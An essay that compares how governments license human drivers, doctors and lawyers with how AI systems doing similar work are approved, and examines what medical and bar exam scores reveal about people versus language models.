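# Should AI systems be certified to the standard we license humans to?

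## Licences for people and approval for machines

Most countries forbid people to drive a car, treat patients or represent clients in court without a licence, which a public authority grants and can revoke. AI systems now do parts of all three jobs. Driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities, software reads medical scans, and chatbots draft contracts. None of these systems holds the kind of licence a person holds. Other laws, mostly written for products, determine whether they may operate. These laws sometimes impose far stricter requirements than any a person faces, and sometimes impose none.

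### The kinds of permission

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016), distinguishes licences from certifications by their legal effect. A government agency awards a licence, and working without one is illegal. A professional organisation awards a certification to someone who has shown competence, but that person could lawfully do the work without it. Both usually expire and need renewing. About 22 per cent of employed Americans held a licence in 2015. The share was nearly three-quarters among healthcare practitioners and technical staff, and 64 per cent among people in legal occupations. Certification has a wider meaning when applied to products. It is a statement by an assessing body that a person, product or system meets a stated standard, and the law sometimes requires it.

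Cars have type approval, which is official approval of a design. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it in *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* as confirmation that production samples of a type of vehicle will meet specified performance standards. An independent body tests the samples and checks that the manufacturer can keep later vehicles the same as the ones tested. This second requirement is called conformity of production, and the authority cannot issue the approval without it. The manufacturer then issues a certificate for each vehicle it builds, so one examination can cover a production run of any length. If later vehicles stop matching the samples, the authority can withdraw the approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without type approval.

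In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the manufacturer holds any clearance or approval. The most common route is clearance, also called 510(k). According to the FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*, the manufacturer must show, at least 90 days before marketing a device, that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. Premarket approval is stricter and requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device of low to moderate risk, which can then serve as the comparison for later clearances. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the clearance standard as comparative, whereas premarket approval rests on an independent demonstration. An AI tool can therefore reach hospitals because it matches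 an earlier device, without being compared directly with a doctor. If a device proves unsafe, the FDA can order a recall.

A safety case is the argument a developer puts to a regulator, and unlike a licence or an approval, it permits nothing by itself. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, defines it as one or more documents presenting a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument that a given system is safe in a given context. Nuclear plants and the oil and gas industry have used safety cases for years. The developer chooses the mix of tests and evidence, and the regulator scrutinises the argument and may run its own tests. The commissions, which advise on law reform, wanted a named senior person to sign each case and to face criminal penalties for failing to take proper care that it was correct and complete. Because the argument concerns one system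 in one context, a change to either can invalidate it.

### Three paths for a person

According to the *California Driver's Handbook*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives new drivers a vision test, a multiple-choice test on the rules of the road (with three attempts before they must reapply) and a driving test with an examiner. Someone with no licence first applies for an instruction permit, which lets them practise. The DMV says applicants under 18 must also hold the permit for six months, complete driver education and driver training, and practise for at least 50 hours with a licensed adult, including ten hours at night. Adults have no such minimums, and the DMV does not look into any applicant's character.

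The examiner checks that the car's horn, brake lights, tyres and seat belts work. But the applicant may not use adaptive cruise control or automated parking, because the driving test is meant to "evaluate your abilities, not the vehicle's technology". The person and the machine are checked separately.

In return, the new driver gets broad permission. A licence "allows you to drive on public roads", according to the *California Driver's Handbook Quick Reference* (2025), within a class of vehicle. For the first year, drivers under 18 may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and they may not carry passengers under 20 unless accompanied by a parent, a guardian or a licensed driver of at least 25. Adults ordinarily face no restrictions on streets, speeds or weather beyond the traffic laws that apply to everyone.

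Most drivers never repeat the road test. Until 2024, the California DMV gave a written test to everyone renewing at 70 or over. It then dropped the test for those without poor records, as it announced in *Written Knowledge Test Requirement Eliminated for Most California Driver's License Renewals* (2024). Drivers of that age must still renew in person and pass a vision test. Drivers lose their licences mainly for bad conduct or bad health. The DMV puts a driver on a year's probation, including a six-month suspension, for collecting four penalty points within 12 months, six within 24 or eight within 36. Doctors must also report patients with conditions, such as lapses of consciousness, that may make them unsafe to drive.

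The path to a medical licence is much longer, though it has some of the same parts. In California, as in other American states, an applicant must graduate from an accredited medical school, pass a national series of exams, have a clean enough criminal record and complete a residency, which is a period of supervised work in a hospital. The licence is general, so a newly licensed psychiatrist may legally perform surgery. Hospitals set narrower limits. According to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they credential a doctor for specific procedures, review the outcomes and can suspend those privileges. Doctors must keep up continuing education, and specialists who want to stay certified by their specialty's board must also take periodic tests of knowledge. State medical boards investigate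 complaints and can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence. Their decisions go into a national data bank.

California ordinarily expects lawyers to have a law degree, though it also allows study in a law office. Applicants sit the bar examination and a separate examination in professional ethics. The State Bar then investigates their moral character, including past convictions and candour on the application. Lawyers need no equivalent of a medical residency and may take clients as soon as they are sworn in. They must complete continuing education, and the state's Supreme Court can suspend or disbar them.

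### The same work done by a machine

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California applies to the same DMV, which replaced its rules for these vehicles in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a fixed order of testing with a safety driver in the car, then testing without one, then commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager's 50 hours come to 1,500 miles, against 100,000 for a light vehicle over both phases. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the company's permit covers a whole fleet and the teenager's licence covers one person.

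Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's account of the same rules, reports that in addition to the mileage, the company must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas and prove that it could pay damages. The DMV evaluates the substance of the case. The nearest federal equivalent is a voluntary self-assessment, which the federal road-safety agency neither approves nor comments on. Before allowing commercial service, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the regulations do not define. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's utilities commission. After that, the company needs a modified permit, with further mileage and paperwork, for any of seven kinds of change. One of these is a change in the days of operation, for which a licensed human driver needs no permission.

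Britain has designed a scheme with more layers. Type approval was never meant to test driving skill, because until recently a human did the driving. The law commissions therefore recommended a second stage, called authorisation, to decide whether an approved vehicle may also drive itself. The authorisation authority would examine each self-driving feature and state its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and places it was built for. It would also register a company to answer for how the vehicle drives. A separate regulator would monitor the vehicles in use, with powers ranging from issuing warnings to withdrawing the authorisation. Parliament adopted this structure in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* consultation (2026) explains that under the Act a vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously, "safely and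 legally", and that the draft principles for judging this use a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark.

In mid-2026, most of this framework still depended on further regulations, according to Simmons & Simmons in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), though a permit scheme for self-driving passenger services had opened on 15 May. London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve opened to paying passengers on 3 September, did not use the scheme. It used cars that the city's transport authority had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the whole journey even while software does the driving. By then, no operator in London had completed the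 first stage of the new permit.

International rules are moving in the same direction as Britain's. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, credible test environments, continuous monitoring after release and a data recorder in the vehicle. Much of this examines the company rather than the car, whereas a human driving test does not examine how the applicant was brought up.

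In medicine, whether software needs approval depends on what its maker says it is for. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) report in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, but they would prefer a licence modelled on the doctor's. The FDA's medical device rules suit a tool that one manufacturer makes for one purpose, such as classifying lung lesions. They fit badly, as Penn LDI points out, when one company builds a general model, a second adapts it and a third supplies plug-ins, because it is then unclear which company should answer to the regulator. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant and claims no medical purpose for it ordinarily needs no clearance, even if users ask it about chest pains or drug doses.

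No agency approves AI systems for legal work or tests legal software before its release. California's Business and Professions Code reserves the practice of law to active licensees of the State Bar, and only a human can complete the steps to become one. An AI system can draft a brief if a lawyer adopts the draft and takes responsibility for it. It can also offer the public help that falls short of practising law, though that boundary is hard to draw.

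The table sets the six arrangements side by side.

| Work | Holder of the permission | Main checks | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, person (California) | The driver | Vision, knowledge and road tests | Public roads, by class of vehicle | Suspension for points or on medical grounds |
| Driving, AI (California) | The manufacturer | Staged test mileage, safety case | One system, within the permit's conditions | Restriction or revocation of the permit |
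| Medicine, person (California) | The doctor | Degree, national examinations, residency | Medicine in general | Suspension or revocation by the state board |
| Medicine, AI (United States) | The manufacturer; nobody for a general chatbot | Equivalence to an earlier device, or independent evidence | The stated intended use | Recall or withdrawal |
| Law, person (California) | The lawyer | Usually a degree; bar and ethics examinations; character | Legal work in general | Suspension or disbarment |
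| Law, AI (California) | Nobody | None | Work a lawyer adopts, or help short of legal practice | No permission to withdraw |

### One person or one design

When the state licenses a person, it trusts that person across a wide range of situations. A driving examiner sees perhaps twenty minutes of driving and infers that the applicant will cope with snow, an unfamiliar city and road layouts that don't exist yet. Product approval covers every copy of a design, but only within stated limits. A mistaken approval can therefore put a whole fleet of bad drivers on the road, while a mistaken licence adds one. This partly explains why regulators require so much more of a design than of a person, but it doesn't settle how much more they should require.

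The distinction between licensing people and approving machines is not absolute. Pilots hold a general certificate but also need a rating for particular types of aircraft. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, offers this as a model for narrower credentials in other professions. A teenage driver's night-time curfew is a small operational design domain that lapses with time.

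An AI system without its own approval can often work under a human's licence. This is how Wayve's cars carry passengers in London and how language models write much of a diagnosis or a contract. The law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe and a licensed attorney to appear in court, as Lovén observes, but licensing bodies have not settled what professionals vouch for when they sign work whose substance came from a model. The person in the driving seat in London is at least watching the road, but when someone at home asks a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice, no licensed person is involved.

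AI systems sometimes face stricter rules than people and sometimes looser ones. A driverless car must pass through approval stages that no human driver faces, while a general chatbot may give medical advice that would put an unlicensed person at risk of prosecution. Is this difference justified? Does it keep out, or hold back, systems that would do more good than harm? And what are governments, professions and companies building to certify AI systems that do licensed work?

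## How much human licensing screens out

Strict approval for AI systems looks like a double standard if governments license people carelessly. How careful they are depends on the stage of licensing. An authority can screen applicants strictly, but then barely check on licence holders and hesitate to remove the dangerous ones. The weak stages differ between driving, medicine and law.

### Getting in

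An examiner learns little from a short driving test about how the applicant drives at night, when tired or with friends in the car. Still, slightly under half of practical car tests in Britain end in a pass, so the test isn't a formality. People who fail can book another attempt, so it probably delays far more people than it permanently keeps off the road. The test also measures skill, so a skilled driver who habitually speeds or drinks before driving may still pass.

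Doctors with an American MD and most doctors who trained abroad must pass the three Steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to USMLE's *Performance Data*, nearly all students from American MD schools pass each Step on the first attempt.

| Exam | US MD schools, first attempt | US MD schools, repeat | Schools outside the US, first attempt | Schools outside the US, repeat |
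|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (2025) | 93% | 71% | 75% | 54% |
| Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (2024–25) | 98% | 70% | 90% | 64% |
| Step 3 (2025) | 96% | 77% | 88% | 63% |

A 98 per cent pass rate reflects the candidates as much as the exam. The exam's management committee sets the pass mark beforehand as a level of proficiency, not a quota. Most of the selection happens before the exam. In a typical year, more than half of the applicants to American MD programmes don't get a place. Doctors from foreign schools have not been through that selection, and a quarter of them fail Step 1 the first time.

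Most law graduates also pass eventually. About nine in ten graduates of accredited law schools pass a bar exam within two years, according to the American Bar Association. In California, only about half of candidates pass a typical July exam, partly because the state admits people from unaccredited schools and partly because its pass mark is high. A record-low pass rate in 2016 prompted David Faigman, dean of the law school UC Law SF, to argue that the pass mark of 144 was shutting out qualified graduates, according to the school. The state lowered it to 139 in 2020.

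### Whether high scorers do better work

A difficult exam can still select the wrong people if its validity is low. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion examiners draw from it, which for a licensing exam is that someone is fit to practise.

Medicine has the best evidence. Norcini and colleagues (2023) matched doctors' USMLE scores to 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. When a doctor's average score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a mid-ranking doctor and one who outscored five-sixths of the group), the patient's odds of dying in hospital were 5.51 per cent lower. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), Abulela, Jurich and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that separates the doctor's influence from the hospital's. Their sample had 150,907 patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia,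 strokes or chronic lung disease, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. The result was similar. A score one standard deviation higher went with 6 per cent lower odds of death, with a plausible range of 1 to 11 per cent. Since 2.7 per cent of these patients died, that comes to between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

This result calls for caution. The second paper reuses the first one's data, so it is not an independent replication, and both came from researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. The original has drawn hostile criticism, including The Sheriff of Sodium's 44-minute *Journal Club* (2024). High scorers may also get easier patients or better colleagues in ways that the statistical controls miss. The hospital also seems to matter more than the doctor. Abulela and colleagues attributed about 12 per cent of the variation in patients'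 risk of death to the hospital and 5 per cent to the doctor. Specialty board certification made no significant difference once they allowed for other factors.

In their data, patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17 per cent lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, a larger gap than the one associated with a standard deviation in doctors' exam scores. Foreign graduates fail the USMLE more often and then compete for scarce residency places, so those who end up practising may be an unusually strong group. If so, tougher screening works, but the data can't confirm that explanation.

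Other medical studies had similar findings. The American Board of Internal Medicine's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) describes research on half a million hospital stays and nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. Those with higher scores on the board's own exam had fewer patient deaths and readmissions. The ratings that supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of residency had no link with patients' outcomes. This suggests that years of observed work may not reveal more than a written test, though perhaps supervisors give nearly everyone similar marks. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked weak results in two postgraduate exams to later sanctions. Some of the older literature is less useful. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*,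 a 2016 review, includes several studies whose main finding was that people who do well in medical school exams also do well in licensing exams.

The evidence for the bar exam is much weaker. In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues compared Nevada bar results with ratings of recently admitted lawyers by supervisors, peers and judges. Scores on the multiple-choice paper had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings (Nevada Lawyer, 2023). Scores on the essays and practical exercises were no more closely related to the ratings overall, although they correlated modestly with the judges' ratings alone.

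Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written bar exam can't test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate facts or negotiate, and that it favours candidates who can afford to study full-time for eight to ten weeks. Nevada's Supreme Court approved a replacement for the state's exam in May 2025. According to Weatherford (2025), in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, the replacement has three components, and future candidates will work with real clients under supervision.

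The studies of patients and of Nevada lawyers cover only people who passed, because those who never passed couldn't go on to treat patients or represent clients. Leaving out the lowest scorers usually makes an exam look less predictive than it is, so the Nevada result doesn't show that someone who failed badly would have made a decent lawyer. For the same reason, these studies can't establish where the pass mark should be.

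### Keeping a licence

Renewal can fairly be called lax in all three fields. Once licensed, most people never have to show they are competent again, except doctors who want to keep a specialty certificate.

It is less clear how much harm this does. A single exam can stay informative for a long time. An earlier study by Norcini's group found that foreign graduates' USMLE scores were still associated with patient deaths a decade later. But the study compared doctors with one another, and they may all have declined together, so it doesn't show that an individual doctor's knowledge lasts. Retesting drivers might catch failing eyesight or slow reactions, but it would do little about those who behave well during the test and badly afterwards. The only real check on those drivers is the threat of losing their licence.

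### Losing a licence

California's threat to take away dangerous drivers' licences is weak. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit newsroom, examined the state's vehicular manslaughter cases from 2019 to early 2024 and obtained DMV reports on about 2,600 of the drivers. Nearly 40 per cent of them held a valid licence. About 150 had received a licence less than a year after the fatal crash, and nearly 400 had since received a ticket, been in another collision, or both.

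The rules explain part of this. A speeding ticket adds one point to a driver's record, vehicular manslaughter adds two, and using a phone at the wheel adds none. Points lead to suspension only when they accumulate quickly, so a driver who got a speeding ticket every six months would never reach the threshold. The law imposes a three-year loss of driving privileges for felony vehicular manslaughter but leaves the decision to the DMV for most misdemeanour convictions. CalMatters found nearly 200 drivers with such a conviction who had a valid licence and no suspension on record. Hundreds of other manslaughter convictions were missing from the DMV's files, apparently by mistake.

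One man killed a passenger in a crash in 2009 and another in 2020, and courts convicted him of manslaughter both times. California's DMV suspended his licence after the second conviction, and police caught him driving anyway two months later. The DMV gave him a licence again in July 2024. The agency told reporters that it follows the law, that it must give drivers a chance to regain their licences, and that the state has no process for revoking one permanently.

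The reporters began with people whom prosecutors had accused of killing someone, so their figures don't show how dangerous the ordinary licensed driver is. Some of those people may also be innocent. But the investigation is good evidence of how the state treats drivers it already has reason to think are dangerous, and losing a licence evidently doesn't stop everyone from driving. Road deaths are also a wider concern in California, where nearly 40,000 people died in a decade, according to a KQED follow-up.

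Medical boards also rarely take serious disciplinary action. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook (2024) counted revocations, suspensions, restrictions and other measures that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise. Boards took 0.81 such actions a year per 1,000 licensed doctors. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and neighbouring Indiana's was 0.17. The report comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tougher boards, but the disciplinary data are federal. Oshel and Steinbrook admit that nobody knows the correct rate. The gap between the two states almost certainly reflects differences between their boards, since it is hard to believe that Ohio's doctors are eleven times worse than Indiana's.

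According to the report, 9,837 doctors accumulated five or more malpractice payments between 1990 and the end of 2023, and 75 per cent of them had never faced any licensing action, even a minor one. For $2.50 per doctor a year, a licensing board can receive automatic alerts from the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, but 32 boards had no doctors enrolled in 2023.

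*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) found that about 1 per cent of doctors accounted for 32 per cent of paid malpractice claims between 2005 and 2014. This figure is retrospective, so it doesn't show that those doctors could have been identified in advance and removed. Most doctors have no paid claims over a decade, so anyone with two lands in the top 1 per cent, and some of those will have been unlucky.

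Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, sorted 881,876 doctors by their number of paid claims from 2009 to 2013, then counted new ones over the next five years. Among doctors with no earlier claims, 3.3 per cent had at least one new claim. The share rose to 12.4 per cent after one earlier claim, 22.4 per cent after two and 37 per cent after three or more. Bad luck can't explain so steep a rise. When the team simulated claims falling on doctors at random within each state, almost no doctors had three in the first period and several more in the second.

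Boards could use this information, but it wouldn't let them remove most of the danger. In the first period, 1,214 doctors had three or more claims. If boards had struck them all off, they would have ended the careers of 765 doctors who had no paid claim in the next five years and, by a rough calculation from the same figures, prevented only about 2 per cent of later paid claims. Most future claims came from doctors with clean recent records. Paid claims are also an imperfect measure, because few medical errors lead to one and some doctors attract claims through poor communication rather than poor technique. Hyman and colleagues favour voluntary help, such as training in avoiding errors, after a single claim and firmer intervention after two or more. That seems a better use of the evidence than mass revocation, and it is more than many boards do now.

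Public discipline of lawyers is also rare, affecting well under 1 per cent of lawyers a year in the American Bar Association's surveys. The figure includes public reprimands, so it isn't comparable with the count of serious actions against doctors. It also doesn't measure how much misconduct went unreported.

### Employers, insurers and courts

Defenders of human licensing can reply that exams and licensing boards work alongside other checks. This argument is most convincing for medicine. Medical schools and residency programmes can drop weak trainees years before they practise independently. Hospitals must check the federal data bank whenever a doctor joins the staff and at least every two years after that. A doctor with several malpractice claims may lose hospital privileges, pay more for insurance or stop receiving referrals.

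Hospitals restrict some doctors whom state boards have not disciplined. Oshel and Steinbrook found 17,054 doctors whose privileges a hospital or similar organisation had curtailed for more than 30 days. State boards had taken action of any kind against only 51.8 per cent of them, and against 54.1 per cent of 933 doctors whom their peers had judged an immediate threat to health or safety. A hospital's decision protects its own patients, but nearly half of these doctors kept a licence with no board action against it, which they could use elsewhere.

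Studdert and colleagues (2019) followed 480,894 doctors from 2008 to 2015 to see what such pressures achieve. Compared with doctors who had no paid claims, those with five or more had 45 per cent higher odds of leaving medicine, and those who stayed treated 11 per cent fewer Medicare patients. They were no more likely to move to another area, which suggests that the data bank has made it harder to escape a bad record by moving to another state. But 92.8 per cent of doctors with five or more claims kept practising, and they had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice. A doctor working alone has fewer colleagues to notice mistakes, so the informal filters may be pushing some of the riskiest doctors into practices where those filters are weakest.

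The reply is weaker for lawyers and weaker still for drivers. In a large firm, partners check a junior lawyer's drafts, and judges can penalise incompetent filings. A new lawyer who opens a solo office has no supervisor, and much of the routine work never comes before a judge. No employer supervises private motorists. Insurers can charge them more and courts can jail them, but usually after the harm has happened.

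### Quality or scarcity

Economists ask whether requiring a licence improves a service or mainly makes its providers scarcer. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed the research and concluded that most studies found no improvement in quality or safety, while licensing often raised prices. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers valued the licensed service more, enough to offset about 80 per cent of the higher price, but workers and customers together were still worse off.

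Midwifery is one exception. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that maternal deaths fell in the early twentieth century when American states began to require licences for midwives. Many midwives then had little or no training, so even a modest requirement could make a large difference.

The general finding doesn't transfer easily to doctors and lawyers. Every state licenses both, so economists have no modern comparison group. They can only study occupations where legislatures disagree about whether a licence is needed. Their work does show that a barrier to entry can be high without protecting anyone, and the bar exam may be an example. It turns away thousands of people a year, which hurts them and clients who can't afford a lawyer, and the best available study found almost no relationship between exam scores and how well lawyers do the job.

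The criticism that human licensing is lax applies best to driving, since almost anyone who persists can get a licence, and some people have got theirs back after killing someone. In medicine and law, it applies only after people have entered the profession, especially to how those with long records of harm are treated. An AI developer who complains of facing more than a doctor's exam is therefore comparing a whole approval process with one part of medical licensing. The complaint is stronger when it compares AI approval with medical boards that took no action against thousands of doctors with repeated malpractice payments.

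## What passing a human exam shows about an AI system

The best AI systems now outscore almost every student on medical licensing exams, and would qualify as doctors if exams were the only requirement. But a score that is good evidence about a person can be weak evidence about a machine, because examiners rely on facts about people that no exam tests.

### From a score to a conclusion

An exam's validity depends on several inferences. Suppose a medical student answers 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The examiners infer that the answers came from knowledge of medicine, not luck or a leaked paper, and that the student would have done about as well on the thousands of other questions they could have asked. They also infer that someone who can diagnose a patient on paper can learn to diagnose one in a clinic. The licensing authority then decides whether the score, along with a degree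 and a residency, is enough to let the student practise.

Ordinary facts about people support each step. Nobody can memorise every question bank. Someone who can solve hard problems can usually solve easier ones of the same kind. A student who can read an exam paper can almost certainly follow a conversation and remember what the patient said five minutes ago. Most people notice when they are confused, and with some practice they can apply a skill in a new setting. Since nearly every candidate has these abilities, examiners don't test them.

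Some inferences from a passed exam are less safe for an AI system than for a person, because the system may have read the questions during training and may solve very hard problems while failing some easy ones. Other inferences are safer for AI. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so luck hardly affects its score, and it doesn't get nervous or tired. It also won't forget what it knew on the day of the exam, as long as its developer leaves it unchanged.

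### Current scores

The strongest evidence on medical exams comes from Germany. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,485 questions from 24 official exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.3 per cent right on the exam that students take after their second year and 98.4 per cent on the one they take after their fifth. On the questions without images, students averaged 71 per cent on the first exam and 75 per cent on the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored at least 98 per cent on both. According to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 had already scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent on Japan's national medical exam.

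Researchers usually measure performance on the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) with MedQA, a public set of its questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on MedQA in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top score of 94.7 per cent. Humans need about 60 per cent to pass, and human experts score 87 per cent. OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2 per cent in 2022.

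The best-known bar exam result dates from 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of candidates. The researcher Eric Martínez later reanalysed the result and put it near the middle of the people who pass, and lower on the essays. Today's models would presumably do better, but a higher score wouldn't be much evidence that they would make good lawyers, because bar scores had almost no relationship with how well Nevada's human lawyers did their jobs.

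### Knowledge or familiarity

Many AI systems have seen the exam questions beforehand. Cirkel and colleagues cite research that found 99 per cent of MedQA's test questions, in whole or in part, in a large public collection of training text. For their own study, they used questions that Germany's exam institute keeps under restricted access. The models still scored nearly perfectly, which suggests that leaked questions explain little of their success, although some German questions circulate on revision platforms.

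Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for memorised questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, either because they had memorised the question or because the options revealed its subject. On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. So familiarity helps, but the models couldn't reconstruct most of the questions they answered correctly.

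Answer options matter more. When the researchers removed them and asked for a written answer, the average score of 12 models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. Two models that Google had trained specially for medicine lost the most, 38 and 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options, but it got only about two-thirds of the questions right, as calculated from the study's cost figures. The change in format explains part of the drop in scores. People also recognise answers they couldn't have produced, and a question written for four options may have several defensible answers without them.

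In a clinic, the right diagnosis may be one that nobody has considered yet. To imitate this, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, JAMA Network Open, 2025). They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the replacement was correct, and tested six models on both versions. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81 to 43 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points. The two models built to reason at length before answering fell less, DeepSeek-R1 from 93 to 84 per cent and o3-mini from 96 to 79. If the models had been working out each answer, their scores should have stayed about the same. The test was small, though, and all six models are now old.

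Newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses. Older ones could lose marks when the order of the options changed. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the same on 100 MedQA questions after the options were shuffled, and GPT-5.5 scored four points higher. The paper concludes that the remaining safety gap is in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

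Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, found a large gap of this kind. They took difficult real cases from a medical journal and replaced the correct diagnosis with "None of the Above". GPT-4o chose that option about 30 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50 per cent; otherwise, they picked a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5.2 chose the last option only 25 per cent of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20 per cent when it read "I need assistance". OpenAI has since released several stronger models, and these rates may not hold for them.

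Multiple-choice exams usually reward both people and AI systems for guessing instead of leaving a blank. Medical schools can rely on supervisors to notice a trainee who never asks for help, but with an AI system, somebody has to deliberately test whether it asks for help.

### Different weak spots

Examiners can learn a lot about a person from a few hard questions, because people tend to find the same things hard. Models often fail on different questions. Cirkel and colleagues found 323 questions on the later German exam that at least two of the top models got wrong. Only 40 of these were among the questions students found hardest, and students averaged 63 per cent on the 323, not far below their usual score. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98 per cent right on questions that at most 30 per cent of students could answer. An exam that separates strong students from weak ones well may therefore miss most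 of what a regulator needs to know about a model.

On the earlier exam, for example, students' average fell from 71 per cent on text questions to 64 per cent on questions with an image. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99 to 83 per cent, so its error rate rose more than twentyfold while the students' rose by about a quarter. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97 per cent of the image questions right. Examiners can assume that a student who reads well also sees well, but they would have to test separately how well each model interprets images.

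Models can also misdiagnose a case because it resembles a familiar one. In *MedEinst* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed about 54 per cent of the original cases, but 10 to 15 per cent of the versions in which a changed detail pointed to a different disease. Doctors make this mistake too, so the result would be easier to interpret with a human score on the same cases.

Most exams also mark each question separately, but a patient needs a series of decisions to go right. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* makes this criticism of how models are usually scored. A system that gets each of six independent steps right 95 per cent of the time will get the whole case right only about 74 per cent of the time.

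### From the exam paper to the patient

In an exam question, someone has already asked the patient the right questions and written down the relevant answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the work left out of the exam the "preformulation gap". Much of a doctor's skill lies in getting the patient's account, and the paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which that account and the referral letter were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

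Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on cases that unfolded in stages. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once they had complete information, according to Technology Networks. They did poorly earlier, when they had to list possible diagnoses.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Oxford that is the most direct test of whether exam knowledge reaches the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine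 themselves in these situations. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group.

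In over half of a sample of 30 transcripts, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of all the conversations, but usually among wrong suggestions, and users were bad at telling which to believe. In one extreme case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one of the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

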